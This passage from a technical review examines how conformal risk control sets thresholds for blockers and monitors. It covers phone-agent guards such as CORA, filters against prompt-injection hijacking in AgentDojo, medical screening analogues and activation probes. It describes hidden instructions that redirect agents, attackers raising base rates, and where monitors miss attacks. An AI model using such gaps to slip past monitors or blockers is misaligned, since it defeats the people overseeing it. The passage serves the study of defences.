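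The developer also has to know the base rate to choose α. If the true base rate is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, a budget of 0.005% permits a miss rate of 50%. For the same reason, the calibration set must have the same mix of harmful and harmless actions as real use, so the developer can't fill it with dangerous examples, as Luo and colleagues could.

Feng and colleagues write that a user can set α to 1% so that, on average, "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful", which suggests a slightly stronger guarantee than the one they prove. Autonomous actions are the ones that run, but the proof bounds the harmful actions that run as a share of all proposed actions. If half of the proposed actions run, up to 2% of those that run can be harmful, and if a tenth run, up to 10% can be. The proof does not cover the share of harmful actions among those that run, which is a selective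 risk, because that share can rise as a blocker becomes stricter, for example if the blocker mostly stops harmless actions.

### When an operator wants a limit on executed harm

Some operators, such as a company that refunds customers for every wrong purchase its agent makes, care more about total harm than the miss rate. An agent that rarely makes mistakes should also score better for it, as it does on the executed-harm rate but not on the miss rate.

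The company could also use money as the loss. Suppose refunds are at most $500 and the company wants to lose no more than five cents per purchase on average. The term B/(n + 1) can then be at most five cents, so the company needs at least 9,999 labelled purchases. It could accept a high miss rate on one-dollar purchases if the blocker caught most of the expensive ones.

*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) applies the same rule where errors are frequent and mostly minor. The system uses one language model's top answer if it scores clearly above the others, and otherwise passes the leading candidates to a more cautious model for the final choice. Users set a limit on undesirable results such as factual errors. A few hundred calibration examples are enough, and a user who gets a wrong answer can usually ask again.

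This kind of budget is harder to justify when one harmful action can't be undone. An insurer may be able to afford an average of one lost life's savings per million actions, but the person who loses them may not. The budget is also harder to justify when an attacker can raise the base rate, for instance by planting hostile pop-ups in a popular app, because the bound then no longer holds.

Even an operator who wants to limit total harm should first check whether the agent already meets the budget without a blocker.

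### Results on phones

Feng and colleagues tested CORA on their own benchmark, Phone-Harm. People wrote 150 tasks with a harmful step, called Harm-150, and 150 harmless tasks. Harm-150 covers 29 apps, including WeChat, Alipay and a banking app. In a third of its tasks the user asks for something harmful, in another third the screen shows content meant to redirect the agent, and in the rest the agent makes a mistake of its own. They count an action as harmful if it would violate the user's fixed goal or contribute to an unsafe outcome. This definition is much broader than "catastrophic", and the researchers rate a third of the tasks as only medium risk.

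The table shows the results in the researchers' own measures.

| | Executed-harm rate, Harm-150 | Executed-harm rate, harmless tasks added | "Goal achievement", Harm-150 | "Intervention F1", Harm-150 | "Over-intervention", Harm-150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.40% | 0.20% | 37.5% | 4.3% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.84% | 0.42% | 43.3% | 10.5% | 7.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 5.73% | 2.87% | 54.6% | 57.1% | 7.7% |
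| AutoGLM | 3.58% | 1.79% | 44.4% | 39.6% | 1.6% |
| AutoGLM with a safety prompt | 4.30% | – | 45.5% | 42.6% | 3.9% |
| AutoGLM with a keyword filter | 24.37% | – | 47.5% | 55.9% | 46.2% |
| AutoGLM with a model as critic | 4.30% | – | 46.5% | 44.2% | 3.9% |
| AutoGLM with CORA | 4.37% | 2.19% | 79.8% | 85.3% | 19.2% |

CORA's executed-harm rate was higher than that of AutoGLM alone, 4.37% against 3.58%. Three of the four agents without a blocker would have met a 5% budget, even on tasks designed to cause harm. Adding the harmless tasks halved every agent's rate, but only because the base rate fell.

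A filter that only blocks actions can't increase the harm from a fixed list of them, so the rates presumably come from runs in which the agents proposed different actions. CORA may also have let the agent get further into its tasks. Of the actions that ran, 5.34% were harmful with CORA and 6.42% with AutoGLM alone, a modest improvement.

CORA did much better on "goal achievement", but this measure is hard to interpret. The paper's appendix defines it as the share of steps that run, not the share of tasks completed. AutoGLM, which has no blocker, should therefore score 100%, but the table lists 44.4%. Other figures don't fit their definitions either. For GPT-5 mini, the published share of harmful actions among those that ran is 0.34%, which is lower than the share among all steps, and this is impossible if both have the same numerator.

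"Intervention F1" combines precision and recall for the choice of response to harmful actions. The expected response is to abort when the user asks for harm, to ask for confirmation when the screen contains a hostile instruction, and to reconsider when the agent has made a mistake. The researchers trained the Diagnostician to choose among these responses, which gives CORA an advantage over agents that lack these options. Even so, CORA's response to the purchase in their demonstration would count as an error, because the agent had made a mistake and CORA asked the user for confirmation instead of reconsidering.

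"Over-intervention" is the share of all steps, harmful or not, that CORA sends to the Diagnostician. On the harmless tasks, this share was 0.42%, so CORA would rarely interrupt similar ordinary use. In a separate test on 20 harmless tasks from the AndroidWorld benchmark, AutoGLM completed eight with CORA and six without it. The difference could easily be chance, but there was no sign that CORA made the agent less capable.

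CORA keeps Phone-Harm separate from its training and calibration data, which came from automated runs, so the Guardian has not seen the test tasks. But this separation also means that the test actions aren't exchangeable with the calibration actions, so the conformal guarantee doesn't cover them. The 4.37% is a measurement on new data, and would neither confirm nor refute a 5% guarantee. It may be too low, because the actions were labelled by a language model that was instructed, for two of the three kinds of harm, to answer "no" when in doubt.

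A test on 1,075 held-out actions from the researchers' own data is closer to what the theory assumes. With a 5% budget and the calibrated threshold, 90% of the actions ran and the executed-harm rate was 2.42%. This rate is surprisingly far below the budget, since the method should come close to its target with a calibration set of about this size. The gap may be because the calibration actions differed from the held-out ones, or because many actions had the same score.

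In another test of the same size, Feng and colleagues also counted actions that ran after the Diagnostician reviewed them. At the same threshold, the executed-harm rate was 5.67%, over the budget. If both tests used the same 1,075 actions, the Diagnostician released 36 of the 108 actions that the Guardian stopped, and 35 of the 36 were harmful. The calibration covers only the Guardian's threshold, so any harmful action the Diagnostician releases adds to the harm the user budgeted for. To cover the whole system, the researchers would have to include the Diagnostician's decisions in the loss and check that the loss still never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious.

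On its own, the Guardian missed roughly 20% to 27% of the harmful actions, although its executed-harm rate was only 2.42%. It let 26 through, out of a total between 95 and 132. The total must be at least 95 because that many harmful actions ran when the researchers replaced the Diagnostician with simple rules, and the other counts rule out more than 132.

### Catching unsafe runs on MobileRisk

MobileRisk gives a more direct measure of misses. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) built it in *OS-Sentinel* from 102 unsafe and 102 safe recordings of phone agents. CORA caught 78 of the unsafe recordings (76.5%) and flagged 55 of the safe ones (53.9%). Its miss rate was 23.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 33%. AutoGLM alone caught 45 unsafe recordings and flagged 27 safe ones, so CORA caught 33 more but raised 28 more false alarms.

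Feng and colleagues emphasise that CORA's F1 score of 66.4% was the highest of the systems they compared. But a filter that flagged all 204 recordings would score 66.7%, because half of them are unsafe. Sun and colleagues had already reported 73.0% for their detector, which combines fixed rules with a language model and reviews the whole recording.

The comparison with the other blockers is also unreliable. Feng and colleagues describe MobileRisk as having far more safe cases than unsafe ones, and say the critic model reached 86.9% accuracy mainly by calling cases safe. The critic's published percentages fit a set of only 130 cases, seven of them unsafe, of which it caught two (28.6%), while CORA's percentages fit the full balanced set. The critic's 28.6% and CORA's 76.5% therefore don't seem to come from the same test set.

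### Harm hidden in an average over steps

A per-action budget can also allow a lot of harm per task. CORA's average task took about 110 seconds, or roughly five steps. At a 5% budget, the agent could execute about one harmful action for every four tasks, while a user may well expect one for every twenty.

In *G-CARB*, Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) cite CORA as an example of controlling risk per action, and use recorded runs from AgentDojo to show that this can fail to reduce the share of runs with harm. In this benchmark, an agent does office tasks, banking or travel booking while exposed to hidden instructions meant to hijack it. An agent that leaks data once in every 20-action run still meets a 5% budget, because only 5% of its actions are harmful. Yu and colleagues calibrated a filter on the per-action rate. It met its budget, but in three of the four comparisons they highlight,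 harm occurred in as many runs as with no filter (13.3%, 13.3% and 22.5%).

They instead assign a loss of 1 to any run in which harm occurs before the filter stops the agent. Raising the threshold lets the agent continue for longer, so it can't lower the loss, which means conformal risk control applies. In their tests, the average loss stayed within the budget, but with strict budgets the filter stopped nearly every run, especially with one of the two agents. This filter also had access to the earlier steps, which the per-action filter didn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new loss.

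### Separate budgets for risky fields

Averaging can also obscure harm within a single action. When an agent sends an email, it fills in fields such as the recipient, the subject and the body. Text from a web page may legitimately influence the body, but it should never determine the recipient. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) counts a field as violated when untrusted text changes its value against the user's wishes. It groups fields by role, such as target (a recipient or bank account), credential, command and content.

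If fields with a certain role make up a share p of all fields, an overall budget of α permits a violation rate of up to α/p among them. In Rahman and colleagues' data, target fields made up about 12% of all fields, so a 1% overall budget would allow violations in about 8% of them. The developer could lower that limit to 1% by shrinking the overall budget to 0.12%, but the filter would then also stop many harmless values in other fields. Rahman and colleagues prove that a method that uses only the average can't avoid this problem. Two sets of actions can have the same scores and the same average even if all the violations are in email bodies in one set and in recipients in the other.

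They solve this by applying conformal risk control to each role separately, with its own threshold and budget. The score is higher when a field's value resembles the untrusted text more than it resembles the user's request. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, violations got through in 10.5% of target fields under an overall budget of 10%, and in none under separate budgets. On InjecAgent, another collection of hijacking attempts, a 10% overall budget kept violations to 2.9% of all fields but let every attacked target field through. Separate budgets again reduced target violations to zero.

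This protection was expensive. The table shows averages for six models on recorded runs.

| | No defence | One overall budget | A budget for each role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked runs in which a high-risk field was violated | 39.7% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| Tasks completed if the agent drops every suspicious call | 35.1% | 27.4% | 9.9% |
| Tasks completed if it restores a trusted value | 35.1% | 35.0% | 25.2% |
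| Harmless fields stopped or changed | 0.0% | 16.4% | 30.6% |

The difference is partly due to the budgets chosen, which were 10% overall and 1% or 2% for the most dangerous roles. The recordings were also fixed, so the agents couldn't look for another way to finish a task after a block. Separate budgets carried over well to tools absent from the calibration data. Target violations stayed within a 2% budget in all 24 combinations of model and tool set, although no guarantee applied to those tools.

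When Rahman and colleagues removed the attacker's exact wording from the text the score relies on, the score became nearly useless. Recalibration still kept target violations at or below 0.06%, but only by stopping or changing an even larger share of harmless fields, 84%.

Separate budgets don't remove the problem with CORA's loss. The violation rate for a role is the share of its fields that are attacked multiplied by the share of attacked fields that get through, so it is an executed-harm rate for that role. In the AgentDojo data, 85% to 94% of target fields were attacked, so the violation rate was close to the miss rate. In ordinary use, perhaps one target field in 1,000 would be attacked. A filter that allowed everything would then have a violation rate of at most 0.1%, well within a 1% budget.

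Rahman and colleagues therefore also describe a version that calibrates each role on attacked fields alone, which bounds the miss rate however common attacks are. A 1% limit requires at least 99 attacked fields for each role. Their calibration sets contained between 0 and 22 credential fields, attacked or not, so they had to pool credentials with targets and commands. The pooled guarantee holds only on average across the three roles, so the miss rate for credentials could still exceed the limit.

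## Medical screening: selective classification and cases cleared without a doctor

Rahman and colleagues had at most 22 credential fields to calibrate on, whereas a breast screening programme can have hundreds or thousands of confirmed cancers. The screening decision also resembles a blocker's, because an AI system can either clear a scan as normal without a doctor seeing it or refer it to a doctor. Clearing a scan from someone with cancer corresponds to allowing a catastrophic action, so the miss rate here is the share of people with the disease whom the system clears.

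Doctors already use scans to rule out dangerous conditions. *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (2021), which draws on interviews with four clinicians, gives the example of a patient with a suspected stroke, who can receive a clot-dissolving drug only after a brain scan rules out bleeding.

### How a system chooses which cases to decide

A selective classifier decides some cases itself and hands the rest to a person, and its selective risk is the error rate among the cases it decides. The algorithm of Geifman and El-Yaniv looks for a rule that decides as many cases as possible while keeping the selective risk below a target r, except with a small probability δ. It needs a trained model, m labelled examples, and a score for the model's confidence in each prediction. For a neural network, the largest of its outputs for the possible answers works well as a score.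 The algorithm then runs a binary search:

1. Sort the examples by confidence and put the threshold in the middle.
2. Count the examples at or above the threshold, and the model's errors among them.
3. Find the error rate at which the chance of so few errors would be only δ/k, where k is log₂ m rounded up. This rate is the upper bound on the selective risk.
4. If the bound is below r, lower the threshold halfway towards the last one that failed. Otherwise, raise it halfway towards the last one that passed.
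5. Stop after k rounds and return the last threshold with its bound.

The user should check the returned bound, because the last threshold tried can narrowly fail the target.

The algorithm divides δ by k because each extra threshold is another chance for a bad rule to look good by luck. With 5,000 examples, k is 13, so for 99.9% confidence overall, each bound may fail with probability at most 0.001/13. The proof treats the 13 thresholds as fixed in advance, but each one depends on earlier results, so dividing by 13 may not be quite enough.

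In one test, the network sorted small photographs into ten categories, with a target error rate of 1%. It classified 78% of about 5,000 calibration images and got 0.79% of those wrong, or about 31 out of 3,911. The formula in step 3 should give a bound of about 1.5%, but Geifman and El-Yaniv report 0.99%, which seems too low for the confidence they state. On about 5,000 new images, the error rate was 0.92%, which met the target.

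### Why a low error rate can hide every missed disease

Suppose a programme screens 100,000 people, of whom 500 (0.5%) have the disease.

| | People cleared | Diseased people among them | Disease rate among the cleared | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear everyone | 100,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 100% |
| Clear 60% at random | 60,000 | 300 | 0.5% | 60% |
| Clear the 60% with the lowest danger scores | 60,000 | 25 | 0.04% | 5% |
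| Refer everyone | 0 | 0 | – | 0% |

A rule that clears everyone has a selective risk of 0.5%. With a target of 2% and enough examples, Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm would correctly approve this rule as meeting the target, even though it misses every case of the disease.

One fix is to calibrate only on diseased people, which bounds the miss rate directly. The rank rule that Luo and colleagues used for driver alerts gives a marginal guarantee on this rate, and with more diseased cases the same approach gives a high-confidence one. Both bounds still hold if the disease becomes more common, as long as it looks the same on the scans.

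Another is to bound the disease rate among cleared people. (Doctors usually report this as the negative predictive value, which is 100% minus the rate.) If a system only clears or refers, every error it makes is a diseased person it cleared, so this rate is its selective risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm can therefore bound it, but the target has to be well below the prevalence, which is the share of all screened people who have the disease. The two rates are related by

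miss rate = disease rate among the cleared × share cleared / prevalence

In the third row of the table, the miss rate is 0.0417% × 60% / 0.5%, or 5%. To keep it at 5%, the programme would need to limit the disease rate among the cleared to about 0.04%, not 2%. If the disease became twice as common, the disease rate among the cleared would roughly double, but the miss rate might not change.

The two bounds are useful to different people. Someone the system has cleared wants to know the chance of being ill anyway, which is the disease rate among the cleared, while those running a programme to find cancers early need to know the share of cancers it misses, which is the miss rate.

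### Polyps: a guarantee that counts pixels

In *Conformal Risk Training*, Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025) tested miss-rate control on a neural network that outlines polyps, growths in the gut that can turn into cancer, in images from four public collections. They set the network's threshold by conformal risk control, with limits of 1%, 5% and 10% on the average share of polyp pixels it missed. Over ten random splits of the images, the average miss rate met all three limits. With the 1% limit, however, the network wrongly marked as many as 80% of the healthy pixels.

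Ordinary training doesn't optimise a network for the threshold it will later use, so Yeh and colleagues included the threshold in training. They split each batch of training images in two, used one half to compute the threshold that met the limit on the miss rate, and adjusted the network to reduce false positives on the other half at that threshold. The threshold equals the network's score for one polyp pixel, so training can raise the threshold by raising that score. This method cut the false-positive rate by 23% to 42% on average, and the miss rate stayed within its limits. Setting the final threshold still requires new images, because the network may have overfitted to its training images.

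The guarantee applies to pixels rather than to whole polyps or patients. If a network outlines 95 polyps perfectly and misses five entirely, its average miss rate is 5%, the same as if it missed 5% of every polyp at the edge, but the outcome is much worse for the five patients whose polyps it missed. Yeh and colleagues also extended the method to limit the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 10%, which would help distinguish these two situations. However, they tested that version on battery trading, not on polyps.

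### A 90% guarantee that released 39% of the dying patients

Ordinary conformal prediction ensures only that the set of possible answers contains the right one for, say, 90% of all patients. It doesn't bound the miss rate or the disease rate among cleared patients. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects patients at risk, using historical records of 123 people with lung cancer, 28 of whom had died within two years. A model trained on another group of patients predicted who would die. The triage system released a patient without review only if survival was the only outcome in the prediction set.

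Deaths were less common in this group than in the training data, so Li and colleagues shifted the model's scores to match the lower death rate. The table gives averages over 200 random splits for a model that used clinical data.

| | Patients sent to a doctor | Right outcome in the set, all patients | Dying patients released |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, before the shift | 100% | 91.7% | 0% |
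| One threshold, after the shift | 42.5% | 91.0% | 39.0% |
| Separate thresholds for deaths and survivors | 95.6% | – | 1.7% |

The shift cut the doctors' work by more than half, and the guarantee still held. But the system also released 39% of the patients who went on to die, which the first two columns don't show. In the worst 5% of splits, it released at least 77% of these patients. About 15% of released patients died, compared with 23% of all patients, so a release was only modestly reassuring.

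This doesn't violate the guarantee. If a share π of patients die and the sets may be wrong for a share α of all patients, all the errors could be among the patients who die, so the guarantee ensures correct sets for only a share 1 − α/π of them. With α at 10% and π at 22.8%, that is 56%. With the same α and a disease prevalence of 0.5%, the formula is negative, so the sets could be wrong for every patient with the disease.

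Calibrating separately on deaths protected dying patients, mainly by sending nearly everyone to a doctor. A 10% target requires at least nine deaths in the calibration set, but a set of 31 patients contained only about seven on average. About three-quarters of the splits had too few deaths, so the system could not clear anyone without a doctor. When Li and colleagues increased the calibration set to 61 patients, it almost always contained enough deaths, but the system still sent 85% of patients to a doctor. The larger calibration set also left only 31 patients for testing, about seven of whom died.

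### Head scans and the quality of the labels

*Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, by Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues, describes a triage system for head scans that bounds the disease rate among cleared patients. It sorts patients into low-risk, high-risk and uncertain groups, and doctors decide the uncertain cases. To choose each threshold, the system starts with the strictest setting and relaxes it step by step until the binomial upper bound on the error rate first exceeds the target. If the order is fixed in advance, there is no need to split δ among the thresholds, because the procedure can fail only if it accepts the first setting whose true error rate is too high, which happens with probability at most δ.

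The researchers used two sets of scans from Massachusetts General Hospital. For the larger set of 9,122 scans, a program extracted the diagnoses from routine radiology reports, and a neuroradiologist checked the extraction. For the smaller set of 827, a neuroradiologist with over 30 years of experience examined the scans themselves. The researchers calibrated on the larger set, with a 5% limit on the disease rate among cleared patients, and tested three ways of combining a scan's slices into one score. The table shows results with a second target, which requires at least 90% of the high-risk group to have an abnormality.

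| | Disease rate among the cleared, routine labels | Disease rate among the cleared, expert labels | Left to doctors, routine labels | Left to doctors, expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression | 5.8% | 12.7% | 3.1% | 4.2% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% | 10.7% | 4.8% | 8.2% |
| Simple threshold | 3.7% | 5.8% | 18.9% | 23.3% |

On scans from the set used for calibration, the system met the limit or came close. On the expert-labelled set, the disease rate exceeded the limit with all three scores and was more than double it with two of them. The patients came from the same hospital, so a new site can't explain this. The researchers attribute the excess to the labels, because the expert found some abnormalities that are missed in routine readings. A scan with a missed abnormality counted as healthy during calibration, much as a mislabelled Atari frame counted as safe.

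Labels can also change when experts disagree about what counts as disease. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) found that predictions became unreliable when the consensus on what counts as a lung nodule differed between training and test data.

The head-scan paper is also inconsistent about what it guarantees. In the text, the guarantee limits the disease rate among cleared patients, but in the formal statement it limits the miss rate, the share of diseased patients who are cleared, counting only cases the system decides. The tables report the disease rate among cleared patients but not the miss rate, which could be much higher than 5%. For example, if 15% of scans were abnormal and the system cleared 80% of all scans, a disease rate of 5% among the cleared would mean it missed 27% of the abnormal scans.

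### Unsupported sentences in medical summaries

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to medical summaries written by a language model. The system flags sentences that the source document doesn't support, so that a clinician can check them. A summary fails if any unsupported sentence is left unflagged. With the limit on the failure rate set at 15%, 5.7% to 12.8% of summaries failed, depending on the collection.

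A summary with no unsupported sentences can't fail, so such summaries lower the average failure rate, as harmless actions did for CORA. In the radiology collection, the summaries had about five sentences each, and 6.6% of sentences were unsupported, so at most about a third of the summaries contained an unsupported sentence. Since 5.7% of all summaries failed, the failure rate among summaries with an unsupported sentence was at least about one in six, which is above the 15% limit.

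The calibration labels came from another language model, so the guarantee is relative to that model's judgment. On 46 documents that clinicians had labelled, the system flagged 88% of the unsupported sentences they had found. Bedi and colleagues warn that the guarantee is an average over all documents and may fail for particular groups of patients.

### A trial in which AI cleared two-thirds of mammograms

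The large screening trials measure how many cancers a system catches and offer no finite-sample guarantee. In a trial in Córdoba, Spain, Elías-Cabot and colleagues let an AI system clear mammograms without a radiologist. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the trial included 31,301 women, and every scan went through two separate processes. In one, two radiologists read the scan without AI. In the other, the AI system gave the scan a risk category from 1 to 10 and cleared it if the category was 7 or lower. Two radiologists read the remaining scans with AI support.

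The system cleared 19,917 scans, or 63.6%. The two processes together found 252 cancers, 11 of them in scans that the system had cleared. By this count, the system cleared 4.4% of the cancers, and 0.06% of the women it cleared had cancer, compared with 0.8% of all the women. The AI process missed 24 of the 252 cancers, including those 11, while the radiologists working without AI missed 54. The AI process also recalled more women for further tests, 5.5% compared with 4.8% for the radiologists alone.

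Elías-Cabot and colleagues applied a fixed threshold to new patients, so the exact binomial calculation gives a distribution-free bound without any calibration, even though they didn't choose the threshold to meet a limit on missed cancers. With 11 misses in 252 cancers, we can be 95% confident that clearing cases without a doctor misses less than about 7% of cancers, provided these cancers are a random sample of those the programme will see. This bound is much tighter than the 28% that auto mode's 52 dangerous actions could support.

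The bound covers only cancers that at least one of the two processes found. It also averages over two kinds of scan. Nine of the 11 cleared cancers were in tomosynthesis scans, which build a three-dimensional image of the breast, although fewer than half of the women had one. If cancers were equally common in both groups, the system cleared about 8% of the cancers in tomosynthesis scans and 1.4% of those in ordinary mammograms. A programme that used only tomosynthesis couldn't rely on the 7% bound.

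Other researchers have set the threshold according to workload. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* includes a 2023 simulation in which researchers chose a score in advance to exclude about half of the examinations. Such a threshold fixes the share of examinations excluded but does not limit the miss rate.

### Cancers that appear later

Researchers can measure what a screening process missed by counting interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal result and before the next screening. A Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary reading by two radiologists. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women compared with 93. According to ScienceBlog's *AI catches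 more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*, one radiologist still read each low-risk scan, so the AI system didn't clear anyone by itself.

The measured miss rate can depend heavily on the length of follow-up. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography system on old scans from 115,973 women in the UK. The original screening had found 876 cancers, and the system missed 8.7% of these. Over 39 months, the women were diagnosed with another 1,125 cancers, either between screenings or at the next one. Counting all 2,001 cancers, the system missed 45.9%, and the first human reader missed 56.3%. Some of the later cancers may not have been visible on the original scans, so some of the misses may have been unavoidable.

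Learned deferral also relies on measured error rates. Google DeepMind (2023) describes CoDoC, a system that learns when to rely on an AI's reading of a scan and when to leave the decision to a clinician. On a large set of historical UK mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25% without increasing the share of cancers missed. *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians* describes a similar system that reduced false positives on lung scans by 11% and clinicians' workload by 93% without losing sensitivity. These results show a good trade-off on the data tested, but they don't guarantee a maximum miss rate at another hospital.

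*Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities* tested an AI system on chest X-rays with thresholds fixed beforehand. At its most cautious threshold, the system caught more tuberculosis than radiologists did but also raised more false alarms. Its results did not influence patient care, so it didn't clear any patients.

### Old thresholds on new machines

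Kelly and colleagues also ran their system silently at 12 London screening sites in 2023, with thresholds chosen from 2016 data. The system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers raised the thresholds, and the system's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The system still ranked scans by risk as well as before, but its scores had shifted.

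Equipment may be part of the reason. In the older data, the system recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model of one manufacturer's machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an older model. With a threshold calibrated on both models, the average false-alarm rate would stay within the limit, but the rate on the newer machines would exceed it.

The shift was in the safe direction because it caused extra recalls rather than extra misses. The researchers could detect it quickly, since every recall is visible immediately. A shift towards more misses would have been much harder to notice. The first period covered 3,678 women, who would have had about 29 cancers detected at screening at the study's average rate. If the miss rate had doubled from 9% to 18%, the system would have missed about five of these cancers instead of three.

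Small subgroups have the same problem even in very large studies. Among 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, the system's sensitivity was 4.8 percentage points lower than the first reader's, with a 95% interval from 16 points lower to no difference. At the average cancer rate, this group would contain about 20 cancers. The study found no systematic disparities between demographic groups, but with so few cancers it couldn't rule out a large one in this group.

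### How agents differ from patients

The statistical methods apply unchanged to agents, but most of the conditions that made these trials informative do not. The Córdoba trial found 252 cancers in 31,301 scans because nearly 1% of the women had cancer. If one action in 100,000 is catastrophic, 31,301 actions would include an average of 0.3 catastrophic ones.

Follow-up is also harder for agents, because a stolen password may never be traced to the action that exposed it, while most undetected cancers eventually cause symptoms or appear on a later scan, and a doctor records them. A developer who counts only the dangerous actions noticed at the time makes the same mistake as a screening programme that counts only the cancers it found itself. Counting that way made Google's miss rate look like 9% instead of 46%. Agents do leave detailed logs, so a developer could recheck a random sample months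 later, when more of the consequences are known.

An agent can also respond to a block within seconds by trying something else, whereas patients don't alter their scans to get past the system. A tumour looks the same whether or not the system referred the previous patient, and a woman usually has one scan every two or three years. Drift comes mainly from new machines and changing populations, and a programme can often recalibrate for those in time.

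A developer could copy the design of the Córdoba trial and have people review every action while the blocker runs silently in the background. To find enough dangerous actions, the reviewers would need a lot of time or an agent that attempts them often. They would also need to be more alert than the paid testers in Anthropic's study, who refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Even then, the trial would measure the miss rate for an agent that responds to people's refusals, but the agent may propose different actions when the blocker makes the decisions.

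## Activation monitors: guarantees per action and per task

An agent may take dozens of actions on one task, so a developer has to decide whether an error limit applies to each action or to the whole task. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) examines this choice for activation monitors, which read a language model's internal state rather than its text.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. An activation monitor, or probe, is a small classifier that uses these numbers to score a danger, such as the risk that an agent is about to follow an instruction hidden in a web page. The model computes its activations anyway, so the monitor adds very little computation. When Gao read activations from a model with seven billion parameters, a single request did not take measurably longer. The model computes its activations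 from the text, so in principle the text holds the same information, but a small classifier may be able to extract it more easily from the activations. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google uses such monitors in its Gemini models to detect misuse, although existing designs trained on short inputs had trouble with long ones.

### A good ranking without a usable threshold

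Researchers usually rate these monitors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC compares all pairs of dangerous and harmless examples, but an alarm uses one threshold, usually one that very few harmless examples exceed. Suppose every dangerous example scores higher than 92 of 100 harmless examples and lower than the other eight. The AUROC is 0.92. If the developer can accept only five false alarms, the threshold has to be above the sixth-highest harmless score, so the monitor detects none of the dangerous examples.

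Something close to this happened in Gao's test on AgentDojo, the benchmark of hijacked office agents. The agent, built on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, received a tool result containing a hidden instruction, and the monitor scored the agent's next step before the agent took it. The same attack succeeds on some attempts and fails on others, so Gao ran each case ten times. The threshold was meant to ensure, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of cases would have a false alarm on at least one of their safe runs.

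One monitor, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 on individual runs, but at the 5% setting it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the hidden instruction at least once. If the 38 cases are independent, its true detection rate is below about 8% with 95% confidence. Part of the gap arises because the AUROC compares single runs, whereas the threshold has to exceed the highest safe score in nearly every case, and the highest of up to ten scores is usually well above a typical one.

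| | What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Detected, 5% setting | Detected, 10% setting | False alarms, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | A message is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| LASR | The model will refuse a request | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo, averaged activations | The agent will obey a hidden instruction | 0.922 (single runs) | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |
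| AgentDojo, activations at the last word | The same | 0.803 | 5.3% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | The agent will fail its task | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

The monitors did better in the first two settings, where they combined activations with the text. At the 5% setting, adding activations to a text classifier raised detection from 37.8% to 64.2% on Models Under Pressure and from 61.3% to 71.9% on LASR. Both results fell short of the 80% minimum Gao had set beforehand. Neither Models Under Pressure nor LASR involves an agent's actions, so the results show that activations can help an alarm but don't measure how well they would help a blocker.

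Choosing a monitor by its AUROC can select a worse alarm. Gao trained another LASR monitor to rank well only where the false alarm rate is below 10%. Its AUROC dropped from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it detected 81.1% instead of 77.8% and raised fewer false alarms. Gao ran this exploratory test after seeing the test results, and a version designed for the 5% setting detected fewer cases than the original monitor.

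### Thresholds that failed on new tasks

The other AgentDojo monitors instead raised too many alarms on safe runs. Gao set the 10% threshold at the fifth-highest score among 100 calibration cases, which should keep the false-alarm rate below 8.9% with 95% confidence. On the test cases, the monitor that read the activations at the last word raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), and the one that combined activations and text did so in 15 (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had been independent draws from one distribution, 14 or more false alarms would have occurred less than 0.2% of the time. A monitor that read only the text also had a false-alarm rate of 20.0%, so the activations were not the cause.

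The test cases used different user tasks from the calibration cases, and the agent may have behaved differently on them. The 100 calibration cases may also provide less information than 100 independent examples would, because Gao kept all cases with the same user task together when splitting the data, and cases that share a task probably resemble one another.

Gao counted independent examples more strictly on ST-WebAgentBench, where an agent operates customer-management software through a browser. The test runs contained 2,237 scored steps, but many came from variants of the same task, so Gao counted task templates instead of steps. Only 23 harmless templates were available for calibration. Even a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate requires 29 at 95% confidence, as with driver alerts. The procedure therefore set no threshold, and the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao rightly does not count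 its zero false-alarm rate as a success.

When there is too little data to guarantee a limit on false alarms, conformal calibration allows every action, which is dangerous for a blocker. If the limit is on misses instead, it blocks every action.

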